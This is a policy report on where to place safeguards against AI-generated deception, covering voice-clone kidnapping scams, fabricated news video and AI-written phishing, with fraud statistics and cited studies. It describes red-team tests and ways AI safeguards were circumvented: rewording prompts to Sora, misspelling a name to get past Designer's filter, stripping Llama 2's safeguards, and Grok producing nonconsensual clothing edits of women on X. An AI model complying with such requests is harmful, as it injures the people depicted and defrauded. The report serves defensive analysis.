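# Choosing where to place safeguards against AI-generated deception: models, output marks, platforms and recipients

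## How synthetic deception reaches its target, and the four places to stop it

Synthetic deception is the use of AI-generated or AI-altered text, sound, images or video to make someone believe something false. For example, a stranger uses an AI copy of a daughter's voice to phone her mother and ask for money. An AI-generated video of an explosion that never happened spreads through public feeds as news. An office worker opens a phishing email, written by a language model, that imitates a trusted sender to extract a payment or a password.

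Plenty of synthetic content deceives nobody. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, uses "synthetic content" for any text, image, audio or video that algorithms have generated or significantly altered, whatever the purpose. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper by the British communications regulator, describes people with the nerve disease ALS who speak through synthetic copies of their own voices, and satirists who put politicians in absurd scenes.

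"Deepfake" is a narrower term than "synthetic deception". The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, applies it to AI-made or AI-altered images, audio and video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition excludes text, so the phishing email is synthetic deception but not a deepfake. Ofcom also distinguishes "cheapfakes", which need no AI. A safeguard that detects only traces of AI will miss the best-known cheapfake, a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that somebody slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words.

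The amount of synthetic deception is hard to measure because most counts rely on victims who noticed the AI. The FBI received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Investment scams made up $632 million of that, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. "Distress scams" that used cloned voices of relatives took a little over $5 million. The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 American adults, estimated that all scams cost about $68 billion that year. Respondents thought AI or a deepfake had played a part in 12% of the scams they described. Because that is a share of scams rather than dollars, multiplying it by the total losses would not give the money lost to AI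 scams.

### From a recording to a wire transfer

*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered from an unknown number one morning in May. A man said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and he played what sounded like the daughter sobbing and apologising. Del Mastro followed his orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. He told her she would find her daughter at a grocery store. When she didn't, she rang her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

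A fraud like this starts with a *source recording*. Arshad does not say where the one in this case came from, but scammers can take samples from videos that people post on Instagram or TikTok. The security company McAfee produced what it scored as an 85% match from three seconds of speech, while *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a survey of the research, puts the amount needed at under thirty seconds. A match score measures acoustic likeness, and convincing a frightened parent is probably easier than getting a high score.

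*Generation* comes next. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes the usual design. One neural network, the encoder, reduces the recording to a compact representation of the speaker's tone, accent, cadence and breathing. A second network, the decoder, uses that representation to turn any text the user types into speech in that person's voice. The American group Consumer Reports assessed six commercial voice-cloning services in March 2025, and four let its researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio after they ticked a box stating that they had the right to do so. Ofcom cites one safety firm's estimate that the price of a clone fell from over $10,000 to a few dollars within a year.

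The caller then needs *delivery*. Internet telephony carries a cloned voice as easily as a real one, and mail providers' phishing filters don't check calls. In Gallup's survey, 15% of scams began with a phone call and 17% with a purchase on a website.

*Belief* depends on the situation the scammer creates as well as on the cloned voice. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people drop their defences when a voice has the timbre of someone they know. But the daughter's voice was on the line only briefly before the man cut it off. He asked whether anyone was with Del Mastro, told her not to speak, and insisted that everything had to happen at once. Such tactics keep victims away from anyone who might suggest calling the relative to check. Several fakes together can also overcome a victim's doubts. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong at the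 engineering firm Arup suspected phishing when he received a request for payment, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like his colleagues. All of them were fakes, and he paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million).

The last step is the *transfer*, which an outsider can often see. Foran (2026), in *'It sounded like my brother'*, reports on Angie McCaw of Smiths Falls, Ontario, who heard what she took to be her brother's voice saying he had caused a car accident. A supposed lawyer then asked for bail money. McCaw withdrew $6,000 at her bank and gave it to a courier who came to her home. The callers came back with a story about a lawsuit, and she withdrew another $6,250 from her line of credit. She rang her brother only after the second withdrawal. Nobody seems to have analysed the call, so the use of a voice clone is unconfirmed, though it is a reasonable presumption.

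Both women discovered the fraud through an out-of-band check, which means confirming a request through a separate channel already known to be genuine, such as a stored phone number. But they checked only after the money had gone, and victims recovered nothing in two-thirds of the scams in Gallup's survey.

### The four layers and the people who control them

Someone could have broken the chain at several points, and the safeguards fall into four layers according to where they act. At the *model* layer, the company that runs the model can refuse to clone the voice (this is called a refusal whether the model or the service around it declines). At the *output* layer, a mark can record that the sound or picture came from an AI system. At the *distribution* layer, social networks, mail providers and telephone companies can block, slow or label what they carry. Finally, the *recipient*, often with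 a bank or an employer in between, can check before acting.

*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines two of the parties near the start of this process. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it to others. The deployer is whoever uses the system, in this case to make content.

Published accounts of how synthetic deception reaches its target tend to leave out either the start or the end of the process. Ofcom groups the countermeasures into prevention, embedding, detection and enforcement, and assigns them to model developers, the sites that host models, and online platforms, but not to banks. Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, describe a supply chain that runs from a handful of developers, through the companies that offer models and rent out computing power, to billions of potential deepfake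 creators. They want the law to focus on the companies, because a few companies are easier to regulate than billions of users. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of image generators, start with the recipient. They point out that a fabricated payment screenshot causes a loss when an accounting team accepts it as proof of payment without checking the transaction records.

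The disagreement is partly about how many people would have to act at each point and partly about what those people know. There are few developers, but they have little idea what a generated voice will be used for. A recipient knows exactly what the caller is asking for, but there are millions of recipients, and any one of them may be very distressed when the call comes.

How much a developer can know depends first on how it releases the model. A *hosted model* runs on its owner's service, so the owner can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, which are the numbers that training produced, and run the model without the developer's supervision. Alibaba releases models both ways. Wu and colleagues list its Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro as a hosted service and its Qwen-Image 2.1 as an open-weight release. Developers build safeguards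 into open-weight models, but users can remove them. Ofcom notes that when Meta released its language model Llama 2, users removed the safeguards and put "Llama 2 uncensored" online for free.

The table shows what each party can ordinarily observe. "Claim" means what the deceiver wants the target to believe, for example that the target's daughter is in danger.

| Party | Request to the model | Account's history | File | Audience | Claim | Money |
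|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Yes | Yes, the user's | Yes, when new | No | Only if the request gives it away | No |
| Developer of an open-weight model, after download | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Social network | No | Yes, the poster's | Yes, as uploaded | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Mail provider | No | Partly, the sender's | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Telephone company | No | Yes, the calling number's | No | Yes, the number called | No | No |
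| Recipient or employer | No | Seldom | Yes, as received | Seldom | Yes | Yes |
| Recipient's bank | No | Yes, the customer's | No | No | Only if the customer explains | Yes |

No row has a "yes" under both the request and the money, and only the deceiver sees the whole scheme. McCaw's bank could see two large cash withdrawals, the second of borrowed money, but knew nothing of the lawyer or the broken nose unless she mentioned them. The company behind the cloning tool, if there was one, may have had the script but could not have distinguished it from a line in a radio play. Sometimes one owner covers two rows, as on X, where the Grok model makes images inside the network that spreads them.

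Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that two people can look at identical pixels and reach different judgements because only one of them can validate the image's history. Marks on the output are meant to pass some of that history along.

### Watermarks, provenance records and labels

A *watermark* is a signal hidden in the content itself, for instance in tiny changes to an image's pixels, that a matching detector can find. Google's SynthID is one. A *provenance record* is information attached to a file about how it was made and edited, with a cryptographic signature so that later tampering shows. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A *label* is a visible notice, such as a line under a video stating that AI generated it.

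Provenance records, watermarks and labels can be used together or separately. Images from OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 carry both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark, according to Wu and colleagues, and a social network could read either one and label the image. A network can also label a video without relying on a hidden mark if the uploader declares it synthetic. EU law made labels compulsory in key cases from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). NIST mentions that a provider could also store its model's outputs and compare a suspicious file against them, which requires no mark on the file. Researchers have not studied this option much.

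All of these methods concern where a file came from. But a real camera can film a staged explosion, and Wu and colleagues stress that a valid provenance record does not establish whether the event shown really happened.

### Three yardsticks

The *burden on honest users* is any trouble a safeguard causes people who meant no harm, such as a refused request, a delayed payment or an accusation. Ofcom warns that a satirist's request for a picture of a politician is hard for filters to distinguish from a malicious one, since the wording of the two may be identical.

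*Ease of circumvention* is how little effort, skill and money a deceiver needs to get past the safeguard. For example, Microsoft's image tool Designer had filters against prompts that named public figures, but users generated sexual images of Taylor Swift by misspelling her name. Circumvention also includes *displacement*, where deceivers who are blocked from one tool or channel move to another. A refusal from a hosted service achieves less if an open-weight model can do the job equally well.

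A safeguard provides *accountability* if someone can show afterwards that a particular party failed, and make that party answer for it. Miotti and Wasil would require developers and providers to prove that they took reasonable steps, and would make them liable for negligence if they can't. A hosted service has the evidence for this in its logs, but the publisher of a downloadable tool mostly lacks it. One legal theory places liability on the *least-cost avoider*, the party able to prevent the harm most cheaply, but in a case like McCaw's it isn't obvious who that is.

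The consent box that Consumer Reports found on four cloning services shows how a safeguard can do well on one yardstick and poorly on another. Ticking it takes one click, which is little trouble for an honest user but also does little to stop a dishonest one. It adds some accountability because the company has a record that the user lied, which helps if someone can find the user. The company may also use that record as proof that it did its part.

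### False positives, false negatives and base rates

Any safeguard that sorts the deceptive from the honest will make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* is honest content or an honest request that it treats as deceptive or synthetic. A *false negative* is a deception that it lets through. How much false positives matter depends on the *base rate*, the share of deceptive cases among everything the safeguard examines.

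The alarm gate at a shop door has the same problem. Suppose 1,000 customers leave in a day and 5 of them have unpaid goods. The gate catches 4 of the 5 and rings by mistake for 2% of the 995 honest customers, or about 20 people. About 20 of its 24 rings are therefore mistakes, and a guard who treated every ring as a theft would be wrong five times out of six. In a shop where 200 of the 1,000 customers have unpaid goods, the same gate, with the same error rates, would catch 160 of them and ring by mistake for 16 of the 800 honest customers, so about nine rings in ten would be right.

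Jia and colleagues similarly argue that a signal used to detect synthetic media may survive every step of a file's distribution and still be useless, because it produces too many false positives for the expected prevalence of such media. They also recommend matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A detector's score can be good enough to decide which videos a moderator reviews first but far too weak to support a public accusation.

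The base rate of deception differs from layer to layer, although figures are scarce. Most people who ask a service to clone a voice are presumably honest, and nearly all the calls a telephone company connects are presumably legitimate, so even a small error rate at either point would affect many innocent people. Requests for bail money in cash, to be handed to a courier within the hour, are much rarer, and very few of them can be legitimate, so a bank clerk who holds one up to make a phone call is unlikely to be delaying a legitimate request.

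## Describing the deception before choosing a safeguard

Anyone choosing a safeguard should first write down what it has to stop, and "deepfakes" is too vague an answer. Five questions bring out most of what matters for the choice:

1. Does the harm depend on somebody believing the content?
2. Is the tool hosted or open-weight?
3. Is the channel public or private?
4. What decision will the recipient take, and how fast?
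5. Would a cruder fake do as well?

### Harms that need belief and harms that don't

A fabricated news clip of a bombing does harm because people believe the bombing happened. If a label persuades them that it didn't, most of the harm goes away, though experiments are needed to find out how often labels do persuade people. But suppose a schoolboy uses an AI tool to make a sexual image of a classmate and posts it in a group chat. The image humiliates her even if everyone in the chat knows it is fake, so an accurate label would barely help her. It would help her more if the tool refused to make the image, the chat service removed it, or the boy expected to get caught.

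In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) similarly argues to researchers who build detectors that victims of such images need workable recourse, platforms that intervene and perpetrators who fear the consequences, and that a detector's verdict after the fact provides none of these. An image that fools nobody isn't strictly synthetic deception, but it can become so. For example, a blackmailer who threatens to send it to the victim's employer is relying on the employer to believe it. Proof that the image is fake would help in that case.

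Political content doesn't always depend on viewers believing it, either. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and campaign consultants. The fact-checkers and officials had expected fakes that deceived voters about candidates, but most of the AI content they saw was of other kinds. Some was openly artificial flattery, such as a video with India's prime minister in place of a dancing rapper, and some was open mockery. Candidates also commissioned AI versions of their own speeches in other languages. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, said his team made one candidate's image "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI-generated. The viewers who agreed with the message didn't care, and a label would have given them no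 new information.

In Taiwan, people worried more about volume. After a mistranslated government alert announced a missile instead of a satellite, accounts flooded social media with posts that AI had reworded so that they didn't look copied. Daepp and colleagues call this "AIPasta". Each post may only state an opinion, but together the posts encourage the false belief that many separate people hold it. Checking the posts one at a time would miss this, while a platform that can compare accounts has a better chance of detecting it.

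Deception can also work by making people disbelieve authentic evidence. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025), a study of Sudan's civil war, describes how the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed an authentic, embarrassing recording of himself as AI-generated. No model had made the recording, so a refusal or a watermark could not have helped. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments replying to Ardol and found that 91% rejected his story, often because the recording contained inside jokes and overlapping voices that commenters thought AI couldn't produce. That reasoning is weaker now, so the same excuse would probably work better.

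### Which harms have arrived

Detection researchers have mostly studied fake videos of public figures. Raza sorted 438 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 by threat. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 (71%) concerned face-swapped or talking-head video of public figures. Another 111 concerned synthetic speech, nearly always in recordings rather than live calls. One paper dealt with sexual images of private individuals, one with content shared on messaging services, and none with detection in real time.

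The 71% share for public figures is approximate, because a program sorted the papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts and nobody checked a sample by hand. Raza did settle ties in favour of the rarer categories, and estimates that the share would still be about half if every low-confidence assignment were wrong. "Face manipulation" would be a better name for the category, because it includes work on datasets whose faces belong to paid actors. Still, Raza found no paper that trained a detector on those datasets and then tested it on intimate images, live calls or messaging apps, so there is little reason to assume that such a detector would work in those cases.

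Raza combines five kinds of source on the harms themselves. Complaints to the FBI come from people, mostly Americans, who noticed a crime and reported it. The Internet Watch Foundation, which runs British hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material, assessed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, but it sees the open web much better than encrypted chats. Editors choose what enters the AI Incident Database, so an entry can show that something happened but not how common it is. Victim surveys mainly provide a baseline from before deepfakes. Press coverage of prominent cases presumably favours the spectacular ones.

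Raza concludes that three harms dominate: sexual images that peers make of one another, voice-clone fraud, and manipulation through private messaging. The evidence seems strongest for the sexual images. In South Korea in 2024, sexual deepfakes circulated in group chats linked to more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. The number of victims is less clear. Raza writes of thousands, but a Korea Times headline in the paper's bibliography gives the education ministry's count as 799 students and 31 teachers.

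The case for voice-clone fraud is weaker. Raza calls it the fastest-growing deepfake harm by reported loss and cites the FBI for losses "in the billions" from synthetic-media fraud. But the FBI counted $893 million for 2025, and that includes every kind of AI-related loss. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, marks AI as not recorded in 2023 and 2024 in its tables for victims over 60, so these figures can't show a trend. The table gives the 2025 figures for the crimes closest to those discussed here. In *business email compromise*, a criminal impersonates a manager or supplier, by email or sometimes by phone, to get a business to send money.

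| Crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Losses in all complaints | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1% |
| Romance and distress scams | 626 | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10 million | $216 million | 5% |
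| All internet crime | 22,364 | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

The FBI identifies AI cases from complainants' statements and the keywords they use, according to a comment it gave The Register, quoted by Shadow AI Watch. A mother who finds her daughter safe at work knows that the voice on the phone was fake. An employee who fell for a well-written email has no particular reason to mention AI, so the phishing figure is probably the less complete of the two. The count could also be too high in places, for instance if it includes victims of bogus "AI trading" schemes that used no AI.

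*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so its AI figure looks like the FBI's count scaled up for under-reporting and adds less information than it seems to.

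Raza found no documented case in 2024 of a deepfake video deciding a national election, but accepts that later elections may go differently. The nearest counterexample is a fake audio recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka from September 2023. A deepfake could still do harm without deciding an election. For example, a false video of an attack could start a panic.

Daepp and colleagues suggest that political deepfakes are scarce because of the risks to the people who would make them, whatever the quality of the technology. Influencers and campaign consultants have reputations to lose and fear prosecution. Scammers are already breaking the law, so using AI adds little to their risk, and the makers of sexual deepfakes often work where the law is unclear or unenforced. The explanation fits what the Indian creators said about themselves. But the researchers interviewed no creators in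 Taiwan, and a foreign government or an anonymous troll group wouldn't feel the same restraint.

### Tools, channels, decisions and cruder fakes

Whether the tool is hosted matters most when the deceiver is careless or unskilled, such as a schoolboy using a free app. A fraud gang with a technician could run an open model on its own machines, as technologists told Daepp and colleagues they did to avoid models' restrictions. By contrast, Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones from ElevenLabs, a hosted service, after it began charging a dollar a month. The price was trivial, but paying it tied users to an identifiable account. Nobody seems to have measured the drop, and some of those users may have switched to other tools.

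A public channel has an operator who can see the content and an audience that can contradict it, while a phone call has neither. But one deception may use several channels. The FBI describes investment scammers who find victims through advertisements, social media or dating apps and then quickly move the conversation to a messaging service. In Britain, 66% of authorised push payment fraud, in which victims send the money themselves, starts online and 17% starts on telecommunications networks, according to UK Finance's *Fraud Remains a National Security Threat as Criminals Steal Almost £1.3 Billion* (2026). Those figures show where contact began, not where the victim became convinced, so a description should follow the deception from one channel to the next.

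Content can also lose its context as it spreads. In March 2024, somebody in Sudan made a fake recording of a militia leader plotting with civilian politicians. Mohamed reports that people shared it as authentic even after its AI origin became public, and that national television also broadcast it.

Whether a correction can arrive in time depends on how quickly the recipient decides. A fact-check published the next morning is too late for a clerk who has already paid, but it is still useful to a voter two weeks before an election. Voters may also have little time, as when the Šimečka recording appeared during the media silence before the vote. Daepp and colleagues found that political deepfakes clustered in such periods and during border skirmishes, when people were still working out what was happening.

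Safeguards that act only on AI output miss cruder fakes, which can be most of the problem. Mohamed writes that in Sudan, false text and genuine pictures in a false context are much more common than deepfakes. This claim rests on interviews with a fact-checking organisation and one researcher, not a count, but it is plausible because putting a new caption on a picture is easy.

Mohamed also examined 106 comments on an X post in which a cloned voice of Sudan's army chief appeared to discuss attacks on civilians. About 82% expressed distrust and 9% trust. Only 10% of the themes in the distrustful comments concerned AI, while 37% concerned hostility to the person who posted it. People who comment on X are not typical of Sudanese viewers. But if these commenters were judging the recording by their politics rather than by the quality of the fake, they might have been much more likely to trust a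 convincing fake that suited their politics.

### Three cases, described well and badly

This report tests the safeguards against three cases. In case A, a caller using a clone of a manager's voice asks a clerk for an urgent transfer. In case B, a fabricated video of a war or an election appears on public feeds. In case C, an employee receives a phishing email written by AI.

| | A: cloned manager | B: fabricated video | C: phishing email |
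|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm need belief? | Yes, the clerk's | Mostly, though partisans may share it without believing it | Yes, the employee's |
| Hosted or open-weight? | Either | Either; an organised group can run its own model | Either; the task is easy for a language model |
| Public or private? | Private and live | Public at first, then often private chats | Private, but the mail provider can scan it |
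| What decision, and how fast? | Pay, within minutes or hours | Share, within seconds; vote or flee, within hours or weeks | Click, log in or pay, often within minutes |
| Would a cruder fake do? | Often: a human mimic, or an email in the manager's name | Often: old footage with a new caption | Yes: a person can write the email |

If the firm in case A describes its problem as "fake audio", it will look for a voice detector, which has to classify the sound during the conversation, after the telephone network has compressed it and lost part of it. Raza knows of no benchmark that tests detectors under those conditions. A better description is "an unconfirmed instruction to send money", which leads to an out-of-band check in which the clerk rings the manager's stored number, however genuine the voice sounded. The check also covers impersonations without AI, which matters because only 1% of reported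 losses from business email compromise came from complaints that mentioned AI. Even if the real share were twenty times higher, a perfect voice detector would not prevent most of the losses.

The call-back won't work in case B, because the video's millions of viewers have no known number they can call to verify it. Most of them also won't investigate a clip before sharing it, so the platform is the most likely place to slow its spread. But if the platform describes the problem as "AI-generated video", it will miss recycled footage and flag satire and candidates' authorised translations. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, told Daepp and colleagues that she knew a video of an American politician endorsing a Taiwanese party was fake because a real endorsement would have caused an international outcry. She relied on the absence of news coverage, which a detector can't find by analysing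 the video's pixels.

The message in case C is phishing because of its false sender, its link and its request. The mail provider or the employee can check all three, whether or not AI wrote the text. Describing the problem as "AI-written text" would instead suggest refusals by the model or a filter for AI prose. The model usually lacks the context to tell a fraudulent payment reminder from an honest one, and the filter would also flag honest emails that colleagues draft with AI.

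Investment fraud, the most costly crime in the FBI's AI figures, fits none of the three cases. It may begin like case B, with a fake celebrity endorsement on social media, and continue like case C, with AI-written messages in a private chat. But the victim is often shown false profits on a screen and encouraged to pay in instalments. A bank that becomes suspicious at the second payment can still prevent the third, whereas case A may involve only one payment.

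## Deciding what the model should refuse

A provider can act before any synthetic content exists. If it refuses to clone the manager's voice in case A, the clerk never gets the call. Providers have five main controls at this stage, and each relies on different information.

*Trained refusals* are built into the model. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, so it tends to decline similar ones. The model has only the words and files in the conversation, so it usually can't find out who is typing or what they will do with the output. Long conversations can also weaken the effect of this training, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

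*Filters* are separate programs that check the request before the model answers it, or the output before the user sees it. An output filter can detect nudity in a picture even if the request didn't mention it. Checking everything with a second large model would take a lot of computation, so researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested "linear probes", which are small calculations on the main model's own internal activity. The probes did about as well as a separate filter model 2% of the main model's size, and required almost no extra computation. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent research, describes a Google DeepMind design in which a probe checks all the traffic and a full language model re-checks only 8% of it. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone. However, Anthropic was concerned with dangers such as biological weapons, and a question about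 culturing a pathogen probably reveals more about its purpose than a request for a payment reminder.

*Blocks on named people* stop requests that name or depict particular individuals. They can identify who is in a picture but not what the picture is for. *Consent checks*, used mostly for voice cloning, require the user to provide evidence that the speaker agreed. *Account review* covers everything a customer has requested over weeks or months, and sometimes what happened to the outputs.

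### Why a phishing email looks like any other email

The best-known argument against relying on the model comes from the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*. It applies directly to case C:

1. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that she has to click on a link. Honest emails do this every day.
2. The malice is in the page behind the link, or in the attachment.
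3. The criminal doesn't have to show the model that page, so the request can be identical to one from a real project manager.
4. A model that can't tell the two requests apart has to treat them the same way.
5. It can therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails.

This kind of misuse doesn't require tricking the model, so better training wouldn't prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where the output arrives. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They make the same point about disinformation, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false ones did.

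Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. A model should refuse to make child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and to reproduce copyrighted text that it has memorised. They originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery too, but corrected this after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person pictured consented. It can refuse the non-consensual images only by refusing all intimate images, which is the same problem as with emails. They still think many developers are right to refuse all nudes, because this inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write emails would.

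The argument assumes that criminals hide their purpose from the model. Some people will openly ask for a phishing email, and a model can refuse them without affecting honest users. The argument also assumes that the model only writes the text. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves imagine a system that scans social media profiles, writes the email, takes over the victim's account and hides the traces. A model doing all of that would have plenty of evidence of the fraud. So the argument is weaker for AI agents that carry out a whole task than for the chatbots of 2024, although a careful criminal can still keep the most revealing parts away from the model.

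### Weighing a refusal against its mistakes

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model and sometimes at the wider system or the context of use. He argues that finding the right place takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out one or the other don't help. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that training models to refuse is not useless. Neither side gives a rule for deciding where to intervene in a given case, but the correction about intimate imagery suggests one.

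Take a group of requests that the provider can't tell apart. Let *p* be the share that come from deceivers or abusers, *H* the harm that refusing one of those prevents, and *C* the cost of refusing an honest one. Refusing the whole group is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a "please click here" email comes from a phisher. Refusing these requests is then justified only if each correct refusal prevents at least 9,999 times as much harm as each wrong one causes. If half the requests to undress someone in a photograph are abusive, a correct refusal only has to prevent more harm than a wrong one causes. Both shares are invented, but they show how Narayanan and Kapoor can be right about emails while O'Keefe is right about other things. A refusal also prevents less harm if the deceiver can easily get the same output elsewhere.

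On this test, case C is a poor candidate for refusals unless the user states a criminal purpose. Case A is a better candidate, even though "please pay this invoice today" is as ordinary as anything in a phishing email, because the provider can ask whether the person whose voice is used agreed, without needing to know what the caller is planning. Case B falls between the two, because a provider may be able to look up whether an event happened but can't easily know whether the user will present the video as fact.

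### Checking whose voice it is

A consent check is only useful if a liar can't easily pass it. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025) covered four services that relied on a tick-box, which NBC Miami lists as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the testers got past that easily. Descript required the user to record a particular statement of consent, which was the only safeguard that proved somewhat effective.

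Some newer services use both kinds of check. *Alania-2* (2026), the technical report on a Turkish voice-cloning system, describes two products. For an "instant" clone, the user states that the speaker has agreed, and the company stores that statement with the voice. For a "professional" clone, somebody also has to read a text live, and software compares the reader's voice with the recordings. The developers admit that the user's word is the only safeguard on instant clones. They also have no policy on public figures beyond requiring consent. A fraudster would presumably choose the instant version, so the live reading does little to protect the clerk in case A.

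In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Complaint Against Speechify for Facilitating AI Voice Cloning Impersonation Scams* asked American regulators to act against Speechify, one of the four tick-box services. It alleges that Speechify has virtually no meaningful safeguards against fraud. This is an advocacy group's allegation, not a finding, but if true, little had changed since the Consumer Reports test sixteen months earlier.

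A live reading is a minor nuisance for most honest users, but some cannot do one. A person with ALS who wants to speak in their old voice may no longer be able to read the text aloud. The clone has to come from old recordings, which an impostor would also have. A dubbing studio may have an actor's contract and hours of recordings but no access to the actor. In both cases, the provider's staff could examine documents instead. That would be slower and more expensive, but otherwise the provider would have to turn these customers away or let anyone clone a voice from recordings without a check.

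People who might benefit from synthetic voices may still want safeguards on them. In *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), a design study, deaf and hard-of-hearing participants worried about how companies would store and use their cloned voices. They proposed explicit consent and ways to hold someone accountable for misuse. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) adds that people should be able to track and withdraw their consent. A hosted service can honour a withdrawal by deleting the clone, but it can't do much about recordings that customers have already made or a clone on somebody else's computer.

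### Requests for false news

For case B, the most direct evidence comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In *OpenAI’s Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) asked OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 for videos of 20 false claims that had recently spread online. It produced 16 of them, 11 at the first attempt and five after the testers reworded the request. Most were presented as news broadcasts. One showed a Moldovan election official destroying ballots, and another showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing a boycott of the Super Bowl. Sora refused to make a video of the National Guard pepper-spraying protesters but made one of immigration officers detaining a toddler, and the testers could find no reason for the difference.

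The 80% figure leaves out one of Sora's main safeguards. NewsGuard skipped six recent claims about named public officials because Sora's policy was to refuse videos of public figures. If Sora had refused all six, it would have produced videos for 16 of 26 claims, or 62%. The block on public figures wasn't perfect. It let through a lookalike of the Ukrainian president on 10 October 2025 but stopped repeated attempts on 15 and 16 October. It also stopped attempts to depict Donald Trump and Elon Musk. OpenAI may have fixed the gap between those attempts at depicting the Ukrainian president, in which case a test like this goes out of date within a week.

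Google's image generator did worse two months later. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, report that Nano Banana Pro produced images for all 30 false claims they tried, including some about politicians. Blocking named people also doesn't help when the picture has no people in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* describes an experimental Google Earth feature, introduced in July 2026, that let users zoom in on any place and type what they wanted a satellite image to show. Google suggested estate plans and the ruins of Pompeii as they once looked, but users could request a bombed airfield just as easily. An update to the article mentions stronger guardrails.

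A provider can often check whether a news claim is true, such as whether Coca-Cola has announced a boycott. It lacks this advantage with phishing, where the page behind a criminal's link is secret. If a system found no such announcement, it could refuse to make a realistic news broadcast about one, but it would then also refuse a comedian whose fake broadcast is false on purpose.

NewsGuard's tests can't measure how often a generator refuses legitimate requests, because they contain only false claims. A generator that refused every request would get a perfect score. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes a different test, in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok allowed all of them, and Meta's tool refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, while Sora showed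 only people who had opted in. A picture of the American vice-president at a protest could be a joke or a lie, so it isn't clear whether ChatGPT's refusals were correct.

The same article describes several uses of AI that were honest or at least undisguised. Andrew Cuomo, a candidate for mayor of New York, used AI in an advertisement to show himself driving a subway train, and California's governor posted AI parodies of his opponents. A block on depicting politicians would stop both. Sora's opt-in rule would allow the first but not the second, since people rarely consent to being mocked. For ChatGPT's images, OpenAI lets public figures opt out by filling in a form. This allows satire but protects only people who know about the form.

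### Grok on X

Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept blanket refusals for intimate imagery. In the winter of 2025–26, xAI's Grok, a hosted model, did not refuse requests for it. These pictures come from the same tools as other deepfakes, and researchers have measured this episode unusually well.

Making and posting such a picture used to take four steps, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026). The abuser had to find a suitable tool, obtain photographs of the victim, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, a user could generate and distribute the image in one step by replying to a woman's photograph and asking Grok to change her clothes, because Grok would post the result in the same thread.

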